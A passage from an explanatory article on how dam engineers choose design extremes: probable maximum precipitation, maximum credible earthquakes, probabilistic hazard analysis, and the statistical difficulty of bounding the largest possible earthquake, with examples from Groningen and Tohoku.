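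An estimate that is too low is easier to expose than one that is too high. The 1973 World Meteorological Organization manual pointed out that an estimate later exceeded by a storm was obviously too low, but that nobody can be certain an estimate is too high or too low when it is made. No storm can prove that an estimate is twice what it should be, yet the dam's owner will complain about the cost every year. An estimate that is slightly too low will usually look fine for centuries. Even if everyone involved is honest, this will probably push estimates down over time.

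### The case against a limit

One theoretical objection concerns the assumption in moisture maximization that rain increases in proportion to moisture. The research reviewed by the National Academies committee suggests that this may be roughly right for long storms, but that in one-hour extremes the percentage increase in rain is 1.5 to 2 times the percentage increase in moisture, probably because condensation releases extra heat. If moisture rises by 25%, the standard method scales a one-hour depth of 200 mm up to 250 mm. On the newer evidence, it should be 275 to 300 mm.

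The standard adjustment seems to be too small for the short, intense storms that small basins respond to. This matters for many dams, since about half of the high-hazard dams in the United States drain less than 20 square kilometres.

A more basic objection is that the rainfall record contains no sign of a limit. Statisticians study this with extreme value analysis, which fits a curve to only the largest observations, such as the wettest day of each year. The usual curve, the generalized extreme value distribution, has three parameters. The location μ moves it left or right, the scale σ stretches it, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the chance of larger events falls away. If ξ is negative, the curve ends at an upper limit:

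upper limit = μ − σ/ξ

If ξ is zero or positive, it has no upper end. The depth z with an AEP of p, for any shape other than zero, is

z = μ − (σ/ξ) × [1 − (−log(1 − p))^(−ξ)]

The following figures are illustrative. They take a location of 100 mm and a scale of 30 mm, and change only the shape.

| Shape ξ | Upper limit | Depth with an AEP of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 200 mm | 198 mm |
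| −0.1 | 400 mm | 325 mm |
| −0.01 | 3,100 mm | 487 mm |
| 0 | None | 514 mm |
| +0.1 | None | 994 mm |

At many rain gauges around the world, the best-fitting shape parameter is zero or positive, which means the fitted curve has no upper limit. More than 5,000 flood records from the United States also suggest no limit. The National Academies committee concluded that the statistical evidence does not support a limit and favours curves with a "heavy tail", in which the chance of very large events falls away slowly.

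This evidence has weaknesses too. A few decades of rain are not enough to estimate the shape accurately, and the table shows how much a small error can matter. Most records also mix different kinds of storm, which a single curve may not describe well. No storm can drop an infinite amount of rain, so a curve with no upper end must be wrong for large enough amounts. These fits can establish at most that rainfall shows no sign of levelling off within the observed range.

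In 1919 Horton assumed that as records grew longer, the largest rainfalls would cluster just below the upper limit and reveal it. This was a sensible prediction, and if confirmed it would have been strong evidence for his view that rainfall has a limit. Later observations have not borne it out, which is still a problem for probable maximum precipitation (PMP).

The table also suggests that an upper limit would be of little use even if one existed. When the shape is strongly negative, the limit is almost the same as the million-year depth, so a designer could use either. When the shape is only slightly negative, the limit is several times larger than any depth worth building for, and a tiny change in the data would move it by metres. The committee made both points when it argued that designers should instead use a depth with a very small AEP.

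Demetris Koutsoyiannis, a Greek hydrologist, argued in 1999 for replacing the upper bound with a very high quantile, a depth with a small but stated chance of being exceeded. Hershfield's K of 15 can easily be interpreted this way, since it was only the highest value among the stations in his sample.

Others had criticised PMP before him. In 1965 an Australian writer, Alexander, proposed dropping the upper bound and estimating exceedance probabilities. The committee also lists Yevjevich (1968), Klemeš (1993), and Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis (2006) as critics. Between them, they objected that PMP does not deliver the zero risk its definition implies, ignores uncertainty and leaves out the extra moisture in a warming climate. Australian guidance has assigned PMP an AEP since 1987, and the American Nuclear Society withdrew it as a design flood standard in 2019 in favour of a probabilistic one.

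### Why engineers kept using it

Critics of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) had the stronger theoretical arguments fairly early on, but they had trouble offering a replacement. In 1992 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the National Academies to review PMP. The reviewers found flaws in most parts of the method, but in 1994 they recommended against immediate widespread changes, partly because of the "lack of a clearly better alternative".

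Rain gauge records cover between 10 and a few hundred years, but dam safety depends on storms with return periods of 10,000 years or more. A statistician can extend a curve that far, but the uncertainty becomes enormous. At Whittier Narrows Dam in California, for example, an analysis of rainfall over the dam's basin put the annual chance of exceeding the probable maximum precipitation at about 1 in 21,000 on average, with an uncertainty range covering nearly a factor of 1,000. An owner deciding whether to spend $100 million on a spillway might reasonably see this estimate as no improvement on a single number from an experienced meteorologist.

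PMP also set a demanding standard. NOAA found in 1980 that the 24-hour PMP in the eastern United States was about four to six times the 100-year rainfall. The 2024 National Academies committee accepted that moisture maximization provides a plausible engineering safety factor, though it may lack a good scientific basis. Using real storms kept meteorologists from combining the worst possible value of every variable, which could have produced absurdly large estimates.

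Estimating probable maximum precipitation (PMP) by the same method across a region standardized the procedure, but dams that met the PMP standard could still face very different risks. In the wettest mountains of the western United States, PMP for 24 hours was only about twice the 100-year rainfall, compared with six times in some deserts. The 1973 World Meteorological Organization manual was therefore only partly right to list more uniform safety and cost among the method's advantages.

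### A limit that moves with the climate

Even a correct upper limit would apply only to a particular climate. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, so the maximum moisture available to a storm increases as the world warms. If rainfall increased at the same rate, two degrees of warming would raise a PMP of 600 mm to about 690 mm. The National Academies committee thought that twice this rate was plausible for storms of PMP size, which would give about 780 mm, but said that extrapolating that far involved massive uncertainty.

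The World Meteorological Organization's manuals of 1973 and 1986 both said that PMP would vary with long-term changes in climate, but ignored those changes on the grounds that they were too slow to matter beside the other uncertainties. That judgement was reasonable in 1973 but is much less reasonable for a dam that will still be standing in 2100. The committee called it "dangerously contrary to the evidence" to neglect climate change entirely.

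One study cited by the committee estimated that warming since 1880 had increased the rainfall in a storm as rare as Harvey by about 20%, and made that amount of rain about four times as likely. It estimated that Harvey's highest three-day total at a long-running weather station, 1,043 mm, now has a return period of about 9,000 years. Kappel and Hultstrand put the return period of Harvey's rainfall at between 100,000 and a million years. The two estimates may not refer to quite the same rain, but a gap this wide is typical of the subject.

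By 2024, Colorado was the only US state that explicitly included climate change in its official PMP values.

### The 2024 verdict

Thirty years after the 1994 review, a National Academies committee examined PMP again and reached a much harsher conclusion. It listed practical criteria for a modern method, including the use of weather radar, a link to probabilities and regular updates. Existing PMP methods failed 20 of the criteria and partly met three. The committee's new definition of PMP replaces the upper bound with an extremely low annual chance of being exceeded, and applies only "for a specified climate period".

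The definition does not specify how low that chance should be. Existing PMP values have AEPs of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million, depending on the location, basin size and storm type. The National Academies committee based its warning of about two catastrophic failures a year on the highest AEP in that range, since 1 in 10,000 at each of 16,000 high-hazard dams gives 1.6 a year.

The sum counts every exceedance as a potential catastrophe, although some dams would survive. It is also only an average. Storms are large, so many years would pass with few or no exceedances, and then a single hurricane would exceed the design rain at dozens of dams.

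It can also serve as a rough check on the existing values. If PMP had an AEP of 1 in 10,000 everywhere, about 80 of these dams should have had rain exceeding PMP in the last 50 years. Far fewer cases are documented, which suggests that the typical AEP is lower. But this is weak evidence, because many of these dams have small basins where a thunderstorm could exceed PMP without passing over a rain gauge.

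To estimate such small probabilities, the committee wants to replace the storm catalogue with computer simulations. Climate models detailed enough to represent individual storms could simulate many thousands of years of weather, under present or future conditions. Statisticians would then fit their curves to the simulated weather instead of to a few decades of measurements, and would no longer need to guess how far a storm can travel. The committee expects this approach to be feasible within about a decade, with improved versions of the traditional method used until then.

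This will be difficult because global models of this kind have only recently become fast enough to simulate a year of weather in a day on one of the largest supercomputers. At that speed, simulating a million years would take about 2,700 years. Researchers can use smaller regions, run many simulations at once and combine results from similar places, but they will probably still have to extrapolate to the rarest storms. The models also tend to make heavy rain too intense, which could greatly distort estimates for the most extreme storms even if it hardly matters for ordinary ones.

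The committee asked NOAA to lead this work and to develop guidance with the federal emergency agency FEMA, the states and dam safety officials on which AEPs society should accept. It also suggested working out the AEPs of the improved traditional estimates and using them to guide the choice, because large, sudden changes in PMP would cause major problems for its users. This is practical, but the new probability may then be chosen partly to fit the traditional estimates.

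The traditional method is still in use. In September 2025, Kappel and Venticinque presented Helene to a national dam safety conference as evidence that PMP estimates based on past storms are useful.

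## How is a maximum credible earthquake chosen?

Engineers choose a maximum credible earthquake (MCE) by finding the faults near a dam and working out the largest earthquake that each could produce. This has a better physical basis than probable maximum precipitation (PMP), because earthquakes happen when rock slips along a fault, and geologists can roughly measure the fault's size. But damage to a dam depends on the shaking at its site, and the same earthquake can shake similar sites very differently. Engineers rely mostly on statistics and judgement to decide how much shaking to design for.

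### The deterministic procedure

Engineers call the traditional method deterministic because it uses a few specific earthquakes and mostly ignores how often they happen. It starts with a list of faults. *Selecting Seismic Parameters for Large Dams* (2010), a set of guidelines from the International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD), recommends studying the area within at least 100 km of the dam, and in many cases 300 km. A fault counts as active if it has moved in the last 11,000 years. For large faults the cutoff is 35,000 years, and major faults count if they have moved repeatedly in the last 1.8 million years.

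The analyst then estimates each fault's Mmax, the largest magnitude it can produce, usually from the fault's length. The National Academies' *Design Earthquake Estimates*, another chapter of the 1985 report on dam safety, includes a curve on which a 10-mile rupture corresponds to about magnitude 6.5 and a 250-mile rupture to about 8.25. Those two points match the San Fernando earthquake of 1971 and the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, but many other earthquakes fall well off the curve.

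Next, the analyst assumes the earthquake occurs at the point on the fault closest to the dam. This may overstate the shaking from any one earthquake, but the nearest stretch of an active fault will presumably move eventually, and a rupture of the whole fault would include it.

The analyst then uses a ground-motion model, a formula fitted to recordings of past earthquakes, to predict the shaking from the magnitude and distance. The simplest measure of shaking is peak ground acceleration, expressed as a fraction of gravity, g. The analyst does this for every fault and keeps the strongest result, which often comes from a smaller fault nearby rather than a larger one far away.

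This works less well where nobody can find the faults. In the United States east of the Rocky Mountains, few earthquakes match a mapped fault, so analysts divide the country into zones with similar geology and assume that an earthquake in one part of a zone could have happened in another. This resembles storm transposition, but it means that the closest possible earthquake to a dam inside the zone is directly underneath it. The National Academies chapter describes this assumption as unrealistically severe and accepts a distance short enough that a closer earthquake is unlikely.

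The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates non-federal hydroelectric dams in the United States, uses a standard assumption instead. This is typically an earthquake of about magnitude 6.5 on an unknown fault 5 to 15 km below the dam (Lee, Gillette and Gutierrez, 2025, *A Comparison of Return Periods of Design Ground Motions for Dams*). Earthquakes of this size can occur even in regions considered quiet. In 1967, a magnitude 6.5 earthquake struck within 3 km of the Koyna dam in India, which stood in the lowest zone on the national earthquake map. The earthquake, presumably triggered by filling the reservoir, cracked the dam, but the dam held.

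### Why a fault has a largest earthquake

Seismologists measure the size of an earthquake by its seismic moment:

M₀ = μ × A × D

Here μ is the rigidity of the rock (how strongly it resists being sheared), A is the area of fault that slips, and D is the average distance it slips. The energy released rises roughly in proportion to the moment. USGS's *Magnitude Types* gives the conversion to magnitude, with the moment in newton-metres:

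M = ⅔ × (log₁₀ M₀ − 9.1)

A fault 100 km long and 15 km deep has an area of 1.5×10⁹ square metres. If it slips 3 m in rock with a rigidity of 3×10¹⁰ pascals, the moment is 1.35×10²⁰ N·m and the magnitude is about 7.35. The table shows what happens if the rupture stops early or continues into a second segment of the same length.

| Rupture | Slip | Moment (N·m) | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 km | 3 m | 1.01×10²⁰ | 7.27 |
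| 100 km | 3 m | 1.35×10²⁰ | 7.35 |
| 200 km | 3 m | 2.70×10²⁰ | 7.55 |
| 200 km | 6 m | 5.40×10²⁰ | 7.75 |

The last row is included because longer ruptures tend to slip further. Even so, the analyst who missed the second segment would be wrong by only 0.4 magnitude units, because the magnitude scale is logarithmic and doubling the length, depth or slip adds just 0.2.

This argument sets a real limit and is much more useful than Horton's hen. An earthquake one magnitude unit larger requires about 32 times the moment. For the 100 km fault to produce a magnitude 8.35 earthquake by itself, it would have to slip about 95 m, far more than in any recorded earthquake. A deeper rupture couldn't make up the difference either, because rock much deeper than 15 km is usually hot enough to flow instead of breaking. The limit also doesn't change as the climate warms. Martin Wieland and Trevor Matuschka,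 who lead ICOLD's earthquake committee, wrote in Water Power Magazine in 2025 that the uncertainties in earthquake hazard are orders of magnitude larger than any theoretical effect of climate change.

Only part of this argument is physics. The analyst can use the fault's area to limit the size of the earthquake only if they know where the fault ends and whether a rupture can jump to the next one. They also have to estimate the slip from past earthquakes. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Assessments*, a set of slides by Abrahamson, a seismologist at the California utility PG&E, estimates the typical magnitude of a fault's large earthquakes as the base-10 logarithm of its area in square kilometres, plus 4. For the 100 km fault this gives 7.18, which corresponds to an average slip of about 1.6 m instead of 3 m. Because the formula is fitted to averages, it will underestimate the magnitude for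 some faults.

Deciding what is "credible" takes further judgement. Some analysts assume that a rupture covers only three-quarters of the fault, which is the 75 km row in the table, although nothing physical stops it there. The National Academies chapter explains that methods for choosing the MCE usually involve some notion of a "reasonable" return period, and that nobody uses the term to mean an earthquake that would not be exceeded in 100 million years.

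### The largest earthquake and the strongest shaking

When a magnitude 6 earthquake struck Parkfield, California, in 2004, instruments near the fault recorded peak accelerations from 0.08g to 1.31g, according to the map in Abrahamson's slides. Differences in distance and soil explain some of that sixteenfold range. But a lot of scatter remains after a ground-motion model accounts for them, because ruptures start in different places and run in different directions, and the rock between the fault and the site is never uniform.

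A ground-motion model therefore predicts a distribution. According to an estimate in the 1985 chapter, the value one standard deviation above the mean could be almost twice the mean. Suppose the median prediction for a site is 0.35g and each standard deviation multiplies it by 1.8. The 84th percentile, one standard deviation up, is 0.63g. Two standard deviations up is about 1.1g, and three is about 2g. Shaking at the site would exceed that third level in roughly one of every 740 repeats of the same earthquake.

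Designers traditionally use the median or 84th percentile of the shaking predicted for the maximum credible earthquake. If that earthquake happens, there is a 50% or 16% chance that the shaking at the dam will be stronger than they designed for. Abrahamson explains that they don't use the worst shaking the earthquake could produce because the largest earthquake is already rare, and combining the two would give an unreasonably unlikely case.

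The choice of percentile can matter more than the choice of magnitude. In one of his examples, a magnitude 5.5 earthquake that shakes the site 1.5 standard deviations harder than expected produces the same acceleration as a typical magnitude 6.5 at the same distance. At that rate, missing the second segment of the 100 km fault would affect peak acceleration less than choosing the median over the 84th percentile. But it would also lead engineers to underestimate how long the shaking lasts, since a rupture travelling at 3 km a second takes about 33 seconds to run 100 km and 67 seconds to run 200 km. Long shaking is particularly dangerous for earth dams, whose soil can lose its strength after many cycles.

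### Adding up all the earthquakes

Once designers accept something less than the worst shaking, they can't ignore the smaller and more distant earthquakes. One of those might exceed the design level by shaking the site unusually hard. Abrahamson gives an example with two faults, in which 0.35g is the median shaking from a magnitude 6.5 earthquake 10 km away:

| Earthquake | Annual chance | Chance of exceeding 0.35g if it happens | Combined annual chance |
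|---|---|---|---|
| Fault 1, magnitude 6.5, 10 km away | 1 in 5,000 | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Fault 1, magnitude 5.5, 10 km away | 1 in 500 | 7% | 1 in 7,000 |
| Fault 2, magnitude 7.0, 20 km away | 1 in 600 | 12% | 1 in 5,000 |

If 6.5 and 7.0 are the largest magnitudes on the two faults, a deterministic analysis using medians would pick the first row and design for 0.35g. With all three rows added together, shaking at the dam would exceed this level about once in 2,300 years. An engineer who considered only the first row might think it was about once in 10,000 years, because the earthquake that set the design accounts for less than a quarter of the risk.

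Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis does this sum for every earthquake that could affect the site. Allin Cornell, an American engineer, published the method in 1968. In symbols, the yearly rate of shaking stronger than some level z is

λ(z) = Σᵢ Nᵢ ∫∫ fᵢ(m) gᵢ(r | m) P(shaking > z | m, r) dr dm

For each source i, Nᵢ is the number of earthquakes a year above some minimum size, fᵢ(m) is the share of them with magnitude m, and gᵢ(r | m) is how likely an earthquake of that magnitude is to happen at distance r. P is the chance that such an earthquake shakes the site harder than z, which comes from the scatter in the ground-motion model. The integrals add up all the magnitudes and distances, and the sum adds up the sources. Repeating the calculation for many values of z gives a hazard curve, a graph of annual exceedance probability (AEP) against the strength of shaking. (For rare events the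 yearly rate and the AEP are almost the same.)

Mmax is still in the formula, as the largest magnitude in the integral. The analyst also needs to know how often large earthquakes happen, and can estimate this from the fault's slip rate even if nobody has ever recorded a large earthquake there. If the two sides of the 100 km fault move past each other at an average of 1 mm a year, the fault takes 3,000 years to build up 3 m of slip, so it can produce a magnitude 7.35 earthquake about once in 3,000 years. This estimate assumes that the fault releases all its slip in earthquakes of that size.

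### Which method is better?

In theory, the probabilistic method has the stronger case. It includes every earthquake source, estimates how likely the shaking is, and allows dams in different places to meet the same standard. It is also necessary for risk analysis. FERC's *Engineering Guidelines* (2020) calculates seismic risk by combining the hazard curve with the chance that the dam fails at each level of shaking and the consequences of failure. If shaking between 0.4g and 0.6g has an annual chance of 1 in 5,000 and would cause the dam to fail one time in 20, shaking in that range adds 1 in 100,000 to the annual chance of failure.

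The 1985 National Academies committee still preferred the deterministic method wherever geologists could identify the faults. Its main worry about the probabilistic method was that American earthquake records cover a few hundred years at most, so the uncertainty in the estimated shaking grows quickly below an annual probability of about 1 in 1,000, and dams need estimates at 1 in 10,000. The committee also noted that analysts usually assumed earthquakes strike at random, although a fault that has just released most of its strain is probably less likely to produce another large earthquake soon.

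Analysts can also misjudge how uncertain their results are. They usually run the calculation with several competing models and treat the spread of results as the uncertainty. Abrahamson points out that a region with few studies has few models, so it can appear less uncertain than a well-studied region. The less-studied region should appear more uncertain, and this error could badly mislead an owner.

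The results can also be hard to use. In one of Abrahamson's examples with a return period of 3,000 years, a magnitude 6 earthquake 15 km away controls the peak acceleration, while a magnitude 8 earthquake 160 km away controls the slower vibrations. A single design spectrum (a graph of shaking strength at different speeds of vibration) that covers both does not describe any real earthquake. Analysts can deal with this by separating the total hazard into individual earthquakes and testing the dam against each one. A hazard curve that keeps rising at very low probabilities is harder to deal with, and this became a serious problem at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada.

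A more practical objection is that better hazard analysis doesn't make a dam stronger. An article from NS Energy argues that, because so much uncertainty remains after the analysis, the money would be better spent on design and construction. This seems right for a new dam, where a few sensible choices can protect against a wide range of earthquakes. It is less helpful to an owner of 400 old dams who has to decide which to repair first.

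In practice, the deterministic method takes some account of probability. Lee and colleagues describe a FERC rule that sets the percentile according to the fault's slip rate. The rule uses the median for faults that move 0.3 mm a year or less, the 84th percentile for those that move 0.9 mm a year or more, and a percentile in between for the rest. The following calculations apply this rule to the 100 km fault, counting only its 3 m earthquakes.

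| Slip rate | Time between earthquakes | Percentile | Time between exceedances of the design shaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm a year | 10,000 years | 50th | 20,000 years |
| 0.9 mm a year | 3,300 years | 84th | 21,000 years |
| 30 mm a year | 100 years | 84th | 630 years |

Between the two thresholds, the rule keeps the risk nearly constant, as a probabilistic analysis would aim to do. But it is no stricter for faster faults, so dams are less protected where large earthquakes are most frequent. An example site in FERC's guidelines has a similar result. The 84th percentile shaking from the MCE there roughly matches the shaking with a return period of 700 years for fast vibrations and 2,000 years for slow ones. For fast vibrations, this means about a 13% chance of exceeding the "maximum credible" shaking in a century.

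*Proposed Earthquake Criteria*, also from the National Academies' 1985 report, had already noted the gap between earthquakes and floods, estimating that MCEs in most areas might have return periods of 500 to 1,000 years or more, compared with 10,000 to 1,000,000 years for PMP. The committee did not consider this inconsistent, since both were "probable maximum events". That is not very convincing, because people living below a dam have no reason to care which kind of maximum event it was built for. The committee itself argued there was little basis for laxer earthquake criteria where lives were at risk. An earthquake may cause a dam to release its reservoir in fair weather, whereas a dam that fails in an extreme flood adds to a disaster already under way.

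### What dam agencies do now

Most agencies now use both methods. Lee and colleagues compared 13 organizations, ten of which deal with dams, and found that the MCE is still common. High-consequence dams are usually designed for the MCE's 84th percentile shaking, and low-consequence dams for the median. Where agencies set a return period instead, the longest is about 10,000 years. That is stricter than the roughly 1,000 years used for bridges, while nuclear power plants use 10,000 to 100,000 years.

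For a high-consequence dam, ICOLD accepts either the 84th-percentile shaking from a deterministic analysis or shaking with an AEP of 1 in 10,000. It says that the return period of the MCE's shaking generally cannot be determined, so an owner who chooses the deterministic option may not know how that shaking compares with the 1-in-10,000 level. According to FEMA, Australia avoids this problem for its most dangerous dams by requiring the greater of the two. Japan sets no return period. Its 2005 draft guidelines refer to the strongest shaking conceivable at the site, and require that the dam still hold its water and that any damage be repairable.

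California's dam regulator starts from the MCE and then checks the probabilities. Near an active fault, it may require the 84th-percentile ground motion, because anything lower would have a return period under 1,000 years. In the less seismically active Sierra Nevada, it may accept the median, which can have a return period of 5,000 years or more.

The Bureau of Reclamation, which owns 484 dams, has gone furthest, replacing the MCE with the probabilistic method in the 1990s. Only a few years earlier, the National Academies committee had doubted that such alternatives would be feasible soon. Reclamation has no fixed return period and strengthens a dam until the estimated risk to the public is acceptable. For one embankment dam in California, this recently meant designing for shaking with a return period of about 20,000 years. Lee and two colleagues, who all work at Reclamation, conclude that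 its practice generally agrees with that of other agencies that base decisions on risk.

The 1985 committee proposed calling the design event the "safety evaluation earthquake", and ICOLD adopted the name in its 2010 guidelines, replacing "maximum design earthquake". An article in Water Power Magazine describes it as the term now preferred to "maximum credible earthquake" (MCE). The two are not strictly equivalent, because the safety evaluation earthquake is a design event that can be based on either the MCE or a chosen probability. The new term is less misleading than "probable maximum" precipitation, because it doesn't imply that stronger shaking is impossible.

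Few people have died because an earthquake broke a large water storage dam. According to *Season’s Greetings and Happy New Year 2026* (Wieland, 2026), the first deaths came in March 2011, when the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake in Japan destroyed the 18.5 m Fujinuma dam and the flood killed eight people. Some engineers conclude that the standards are too strict, but Wieland disagrees because few dams have been through very strong shaking and some that survived were lucky. The reservoirs were low when earthquakes damaged several large dams in Turkey and Syria in 2023. The reservoir behind China's 156 m Zipingpu dam was only 30% full when the Wenchuan earthquake damaged the dam in 2008, and Wieland and Matuschka say it is still difficult to judge how the dam would have behaved with a full reservoir.

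## Can past earthquakes show how large the next could be?

Past earthquakes are a good guide to how often moderate earthquakes happen, but they rarely show the largest magnitude possible (Mmax). An analyst who knows the size of a fault can estimate Mmax from that. Most earthquake catalogues, the lists of recorded earthquakes and their magnitudes, are far too short to replace this estimate where the faults are hidden or nobody knows how many segments can break together. Seismologists in Japan relied on a catalogue and set the maximum much too low for the coast that the 2011 tsunami destroyed.

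### The Gutenberg–Richter law

Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a very regular way. Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter, two seismologists in California, described the pattern in the 1940s:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

Here N(m) is the number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more, a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. When b is 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude.

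The law has no upper end, which can't be right, because a large enough earthquake would need more energy than the rock can store. Seismologists therefore often cut the law off at Mmax. In this truncated Gutenberg–Richter law, the share of earthquakes above some minimum magnitude m₀ that also exceed m is

P(M > m) = [10^(−b(m − m₀)) − 10^(−b(Mmax − m₀))] / [1 − 10^(−b(Mmax − m₀))]

The table compares three regions that have each recorded 1,000 earthquakes above magnitude 5, with b equal to 1. It uses this formula to give the average number of larger earthquakes expected among those 1,000.

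| Magnitude | Limit of 8 | Limit of 9 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 6 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Above 7 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Above 8 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Above 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

A dam would face very different risks in these regions, but their catalogues differ by about one earthquake in 1,000. If the true limit is 9, the chance that the catalogue contains nothing above 8 is (1 − 0.0009)^1000, or about 41%. With no limit, it is 37%. An analyst who sees no earthquake above 8 has therefore learned very little about whether one is possible.

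### Why the upper bound is usually infinite

The most likely value of Mmax, judged from the catalogue alone, is always the largest magnitude recorded so far. Mmax can't be lower than that, and any higher value makes the recorded earthquakes slightly less probable. This estimate is almost certainly too low. Kijko (2012), in *On Bayesian procedure for maximum earthquake magnitude estimation*, found that a widely used method has the same bias even though it also takes account of similar regions. In his simulations, it underestimated Mmax by up to half a magnitude unit. Allin Cornell, who devised both this method and probabilistic hazard analysis, had advised against using the method.

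Holschneider, Zöller and colleagues (2014) showed in *Can we test for the maximum possible earthquake magnitude?* that a confidence interval for the maximum magnitude usually has no upper end. The interval therefore usually can't show how far above the largest recorded earthquake the limit could be.

To construct a 95% interval, the analyst discards every limit that would have less than a 5% chance of producing a catalogue with no earthquake larger than the recorded maximum. Suppose the largest of the 1,000 earthquakes was magnitude 7.8. Even with no limit, about 20% of catalogues this size would contain nothing larger. Because 20% is above the 5% threshold, the analyst can't discard "no limit", so the interval extends to infinity.

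The interval has an upper end only if the largest recorded earthquake is below about 7.5. If the true limit is 9, this happens in about 6% of catalogues, and in nine out of ten of those the upper end is below 9. A finite upper end would then usually mean that the region had been quieter than normal.

Holschneider and colleagues applied their test to Japan, which probably has the best records of large earthquakes. They used 180 earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 9 since the year 684 to see whether the data could distinguish a limit of magnitude 9 from no limit. If there were no limit, a catalogue of this size would contain nothing above 9 about 7% of the time. The catalogue therefore can't support more than about 93% confidence that Mmax is finite, even though we know from physics that it is.

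A 7% chance of missing the larger earthquakes is far too high for a nuclear plant. To reduce it to 1 in 10,000 with the same data, the analyst would have to reject the limit of 9 more than 99% of the time even when it was correct. The analyst could instead wait for more data, but with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the limit, the test would need about 90 earthquakes between magnitude 8 and 9. Japan has had 35 in about 1,300 years, so 90 would take roughly 3,400 years of records. For zones in and around northwestern Switzerland, which has four nuclear plants, telling the lowest proposed Mmax from the highest would take about 500 to 3,700 years, even if the analyst accepted a 5% chance of each kind of error.

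Replacing the sharp cutoff with a gradual one doesn't help, because the few largest earthquakes still determine where the curve bends. The most promising solution, according to the same paper, is information from outside the catalogue, such as the greatest length of fault that can break at once. But that length is usually unknown, and estimates of how fast a fault slips often rely on the same few earthquakes.

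### The gas field dispute

Some statisticians think this is too pessimistic. *Reply to "Comment on 'estimation of earthquake hazard parameters from incomplete data files'"* (Kijko, Smit and Sellevoll, 2017) argues that statistical theory makes it possible to assess Mmax from a catalogue. *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology* (Beirlant, Kijko and colleagues, 2017) applies several methods for doing so to the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands.

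Groningen is an unusual test because people caused its earthquakes. Gas production began in 1963, but the area had hardly any earthquakes until 1986, when the compacting sandstone began to trigger them. The largest, in August 2012, had a magnitude of 3.6 and damaged many buildings because it was shallow. The method estimates the maximum possible magnitude from how quickly earthquakes become rarer near the top of the range. It gave a limit of 3.77, with a 90% upper bound of 4.04.

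Earlier estimates of the maximum magnitude give little reason for confidence. The Dutch meteorological institute put it at 3.3 in 1995, then raised it to 3.8 in 1998 and 3.9 in 2004. The 2012 earthquake exceeded the first estimate by 0.3. At a workshop in 2022, experts who also considered the physics of the field arrived at a range of 4.0 to 6.5 and put almost three-quarters of the probability above 4.25. A magnitude 6.5 earthquake releases about 5,000 times as much energy as one of 4.04. Yue, Tawn and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating experts' belief in upper tail inference for modelling of human-induced earthquake*, call the purely statistical intervals "unrealistically narrow". The experts could also be wrong, and their physical models give conflicting results.

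A lot of money depended on the estimate of the maximum magnitude at Groningen. *Estimating the maximum magnitude of induced earthquakes in the Groningen gas field*, by Bommer, van Elk and Zoback, reports that the Dutch government closed the field in October 2023, citing the threat of larger earthquakes.

Zöller and Holschneider (2016), in *The earthquake history in a fault zone tells us almost nothing about mmax*, want to dismiss estimates of the maximum magnitude based only on a region's own earthquakes, but they probably disagree less with defenders of these estimates than this suggests. Holschneider and colleagues had earlier accepted that such estimates might be usable for people who can tolerate fairly large errors. A 90% bound is wrong one time in ten even if all its assumptions hold. That error rate might be good enough for an insurer with many policies, but a dam owner who wants to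 be safe against a 1-in-10,000 event needs much more confidence than the earthquake catalogue can provide.

### The largest earthquake in the next 50 years

Dams don't have to last for ever, so their designers may not need to know the largest earthquake possible for all time. Zöller, Holschneider and Hainzl (2013), in *The Maximum Earthquake Magnitude in a Time Horizon*, propose estimating the largest earthquake that will happen within a stated period instead. If earthquakes above m₀ happen at random, at an average of λ a year, the chance that none exceeds magnitude m in T years is

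exp[−λT × P(M > m)]

Mmax has little effect on P(M > m) over a short period because earthquakes close to the limit are so unlikely. The paper's example is a quiet region with one earthquake above magnitude 4 every ten years. The first row of the table uses that example, and the other rows apply the same formula to stricter requirements. Each entry is the magnitude that the largest earthquake has only the stated chance of exceeding.

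| Period and chance | Limit of 7.5 | Limit of 8.5 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years, 5% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 50 years, 0.5% | 6.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 10,000 years, 5% | 7.4 | 8.1 | 8.3 |

An analyst who doesn't know the upper limit on magnitude at all can still usefully estimate the largest earthquake over a 50-year period. This holds even for the magnitude with a 0.5% chance of being exceeded, which is roughly the chance of a 1-in-10,000-year event in that time. Over 10,000 years, the unknown limit matters again. *Approaches to Solving the Maximum Possible Earthquake Magnitude (Mmax) Problem*, a review, also finds estimates of Mmax unstable and recommends estimating the maximum for a set period instead. An AI company might similarly try to bound what a model will do before its next safety review.

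The method still depends on the Gutenberg–Richter law holding at magnitudes the region may never have experienced. It also needs a good estimate of how often earthquakes happen, which is hard to get. The 2013 paper used Japanese data that stopped 30 years before the 2011 earthquake and calculated a 7% chance of a magnitude 9 or larger in the following 30 years. *The Largest Expected Earthquake Magnitudes in Japan* (Zöller, Holschneider and colleagues, 2014) used better data and got about 20%.

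Most of that difference probably comes from earthquakes missing from the earlier catalogue, which has 234 of magnitude 7 or more in about 1,300 years, or one every six years. The later calculation used only earthquakes since 1901, which come to nearly one a year. But 20% may be too high, because it implies about ten earthquakes of magnitude 9 since 684, and the 2011 earthquake is the only one on record. Both calculations were made after the 2011 earthquake, and the 2013 paper acknowledges that this was not a rigorous test of the method.

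### Tohoku, 2011

Before March 2011, the Japanese government's hazard map divided the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under northeastern Japan, into segments. The government assumed that the segments would not break together and that the largest earthquake on any of them would be between magnitude 7 and 8. *Tohoku earthquake* (Kagan and Jackson, 2011) gives the official maximum for the Tohoku coast as about 7.7. The government's experts put the chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi prefecture within 30 years at 99%.

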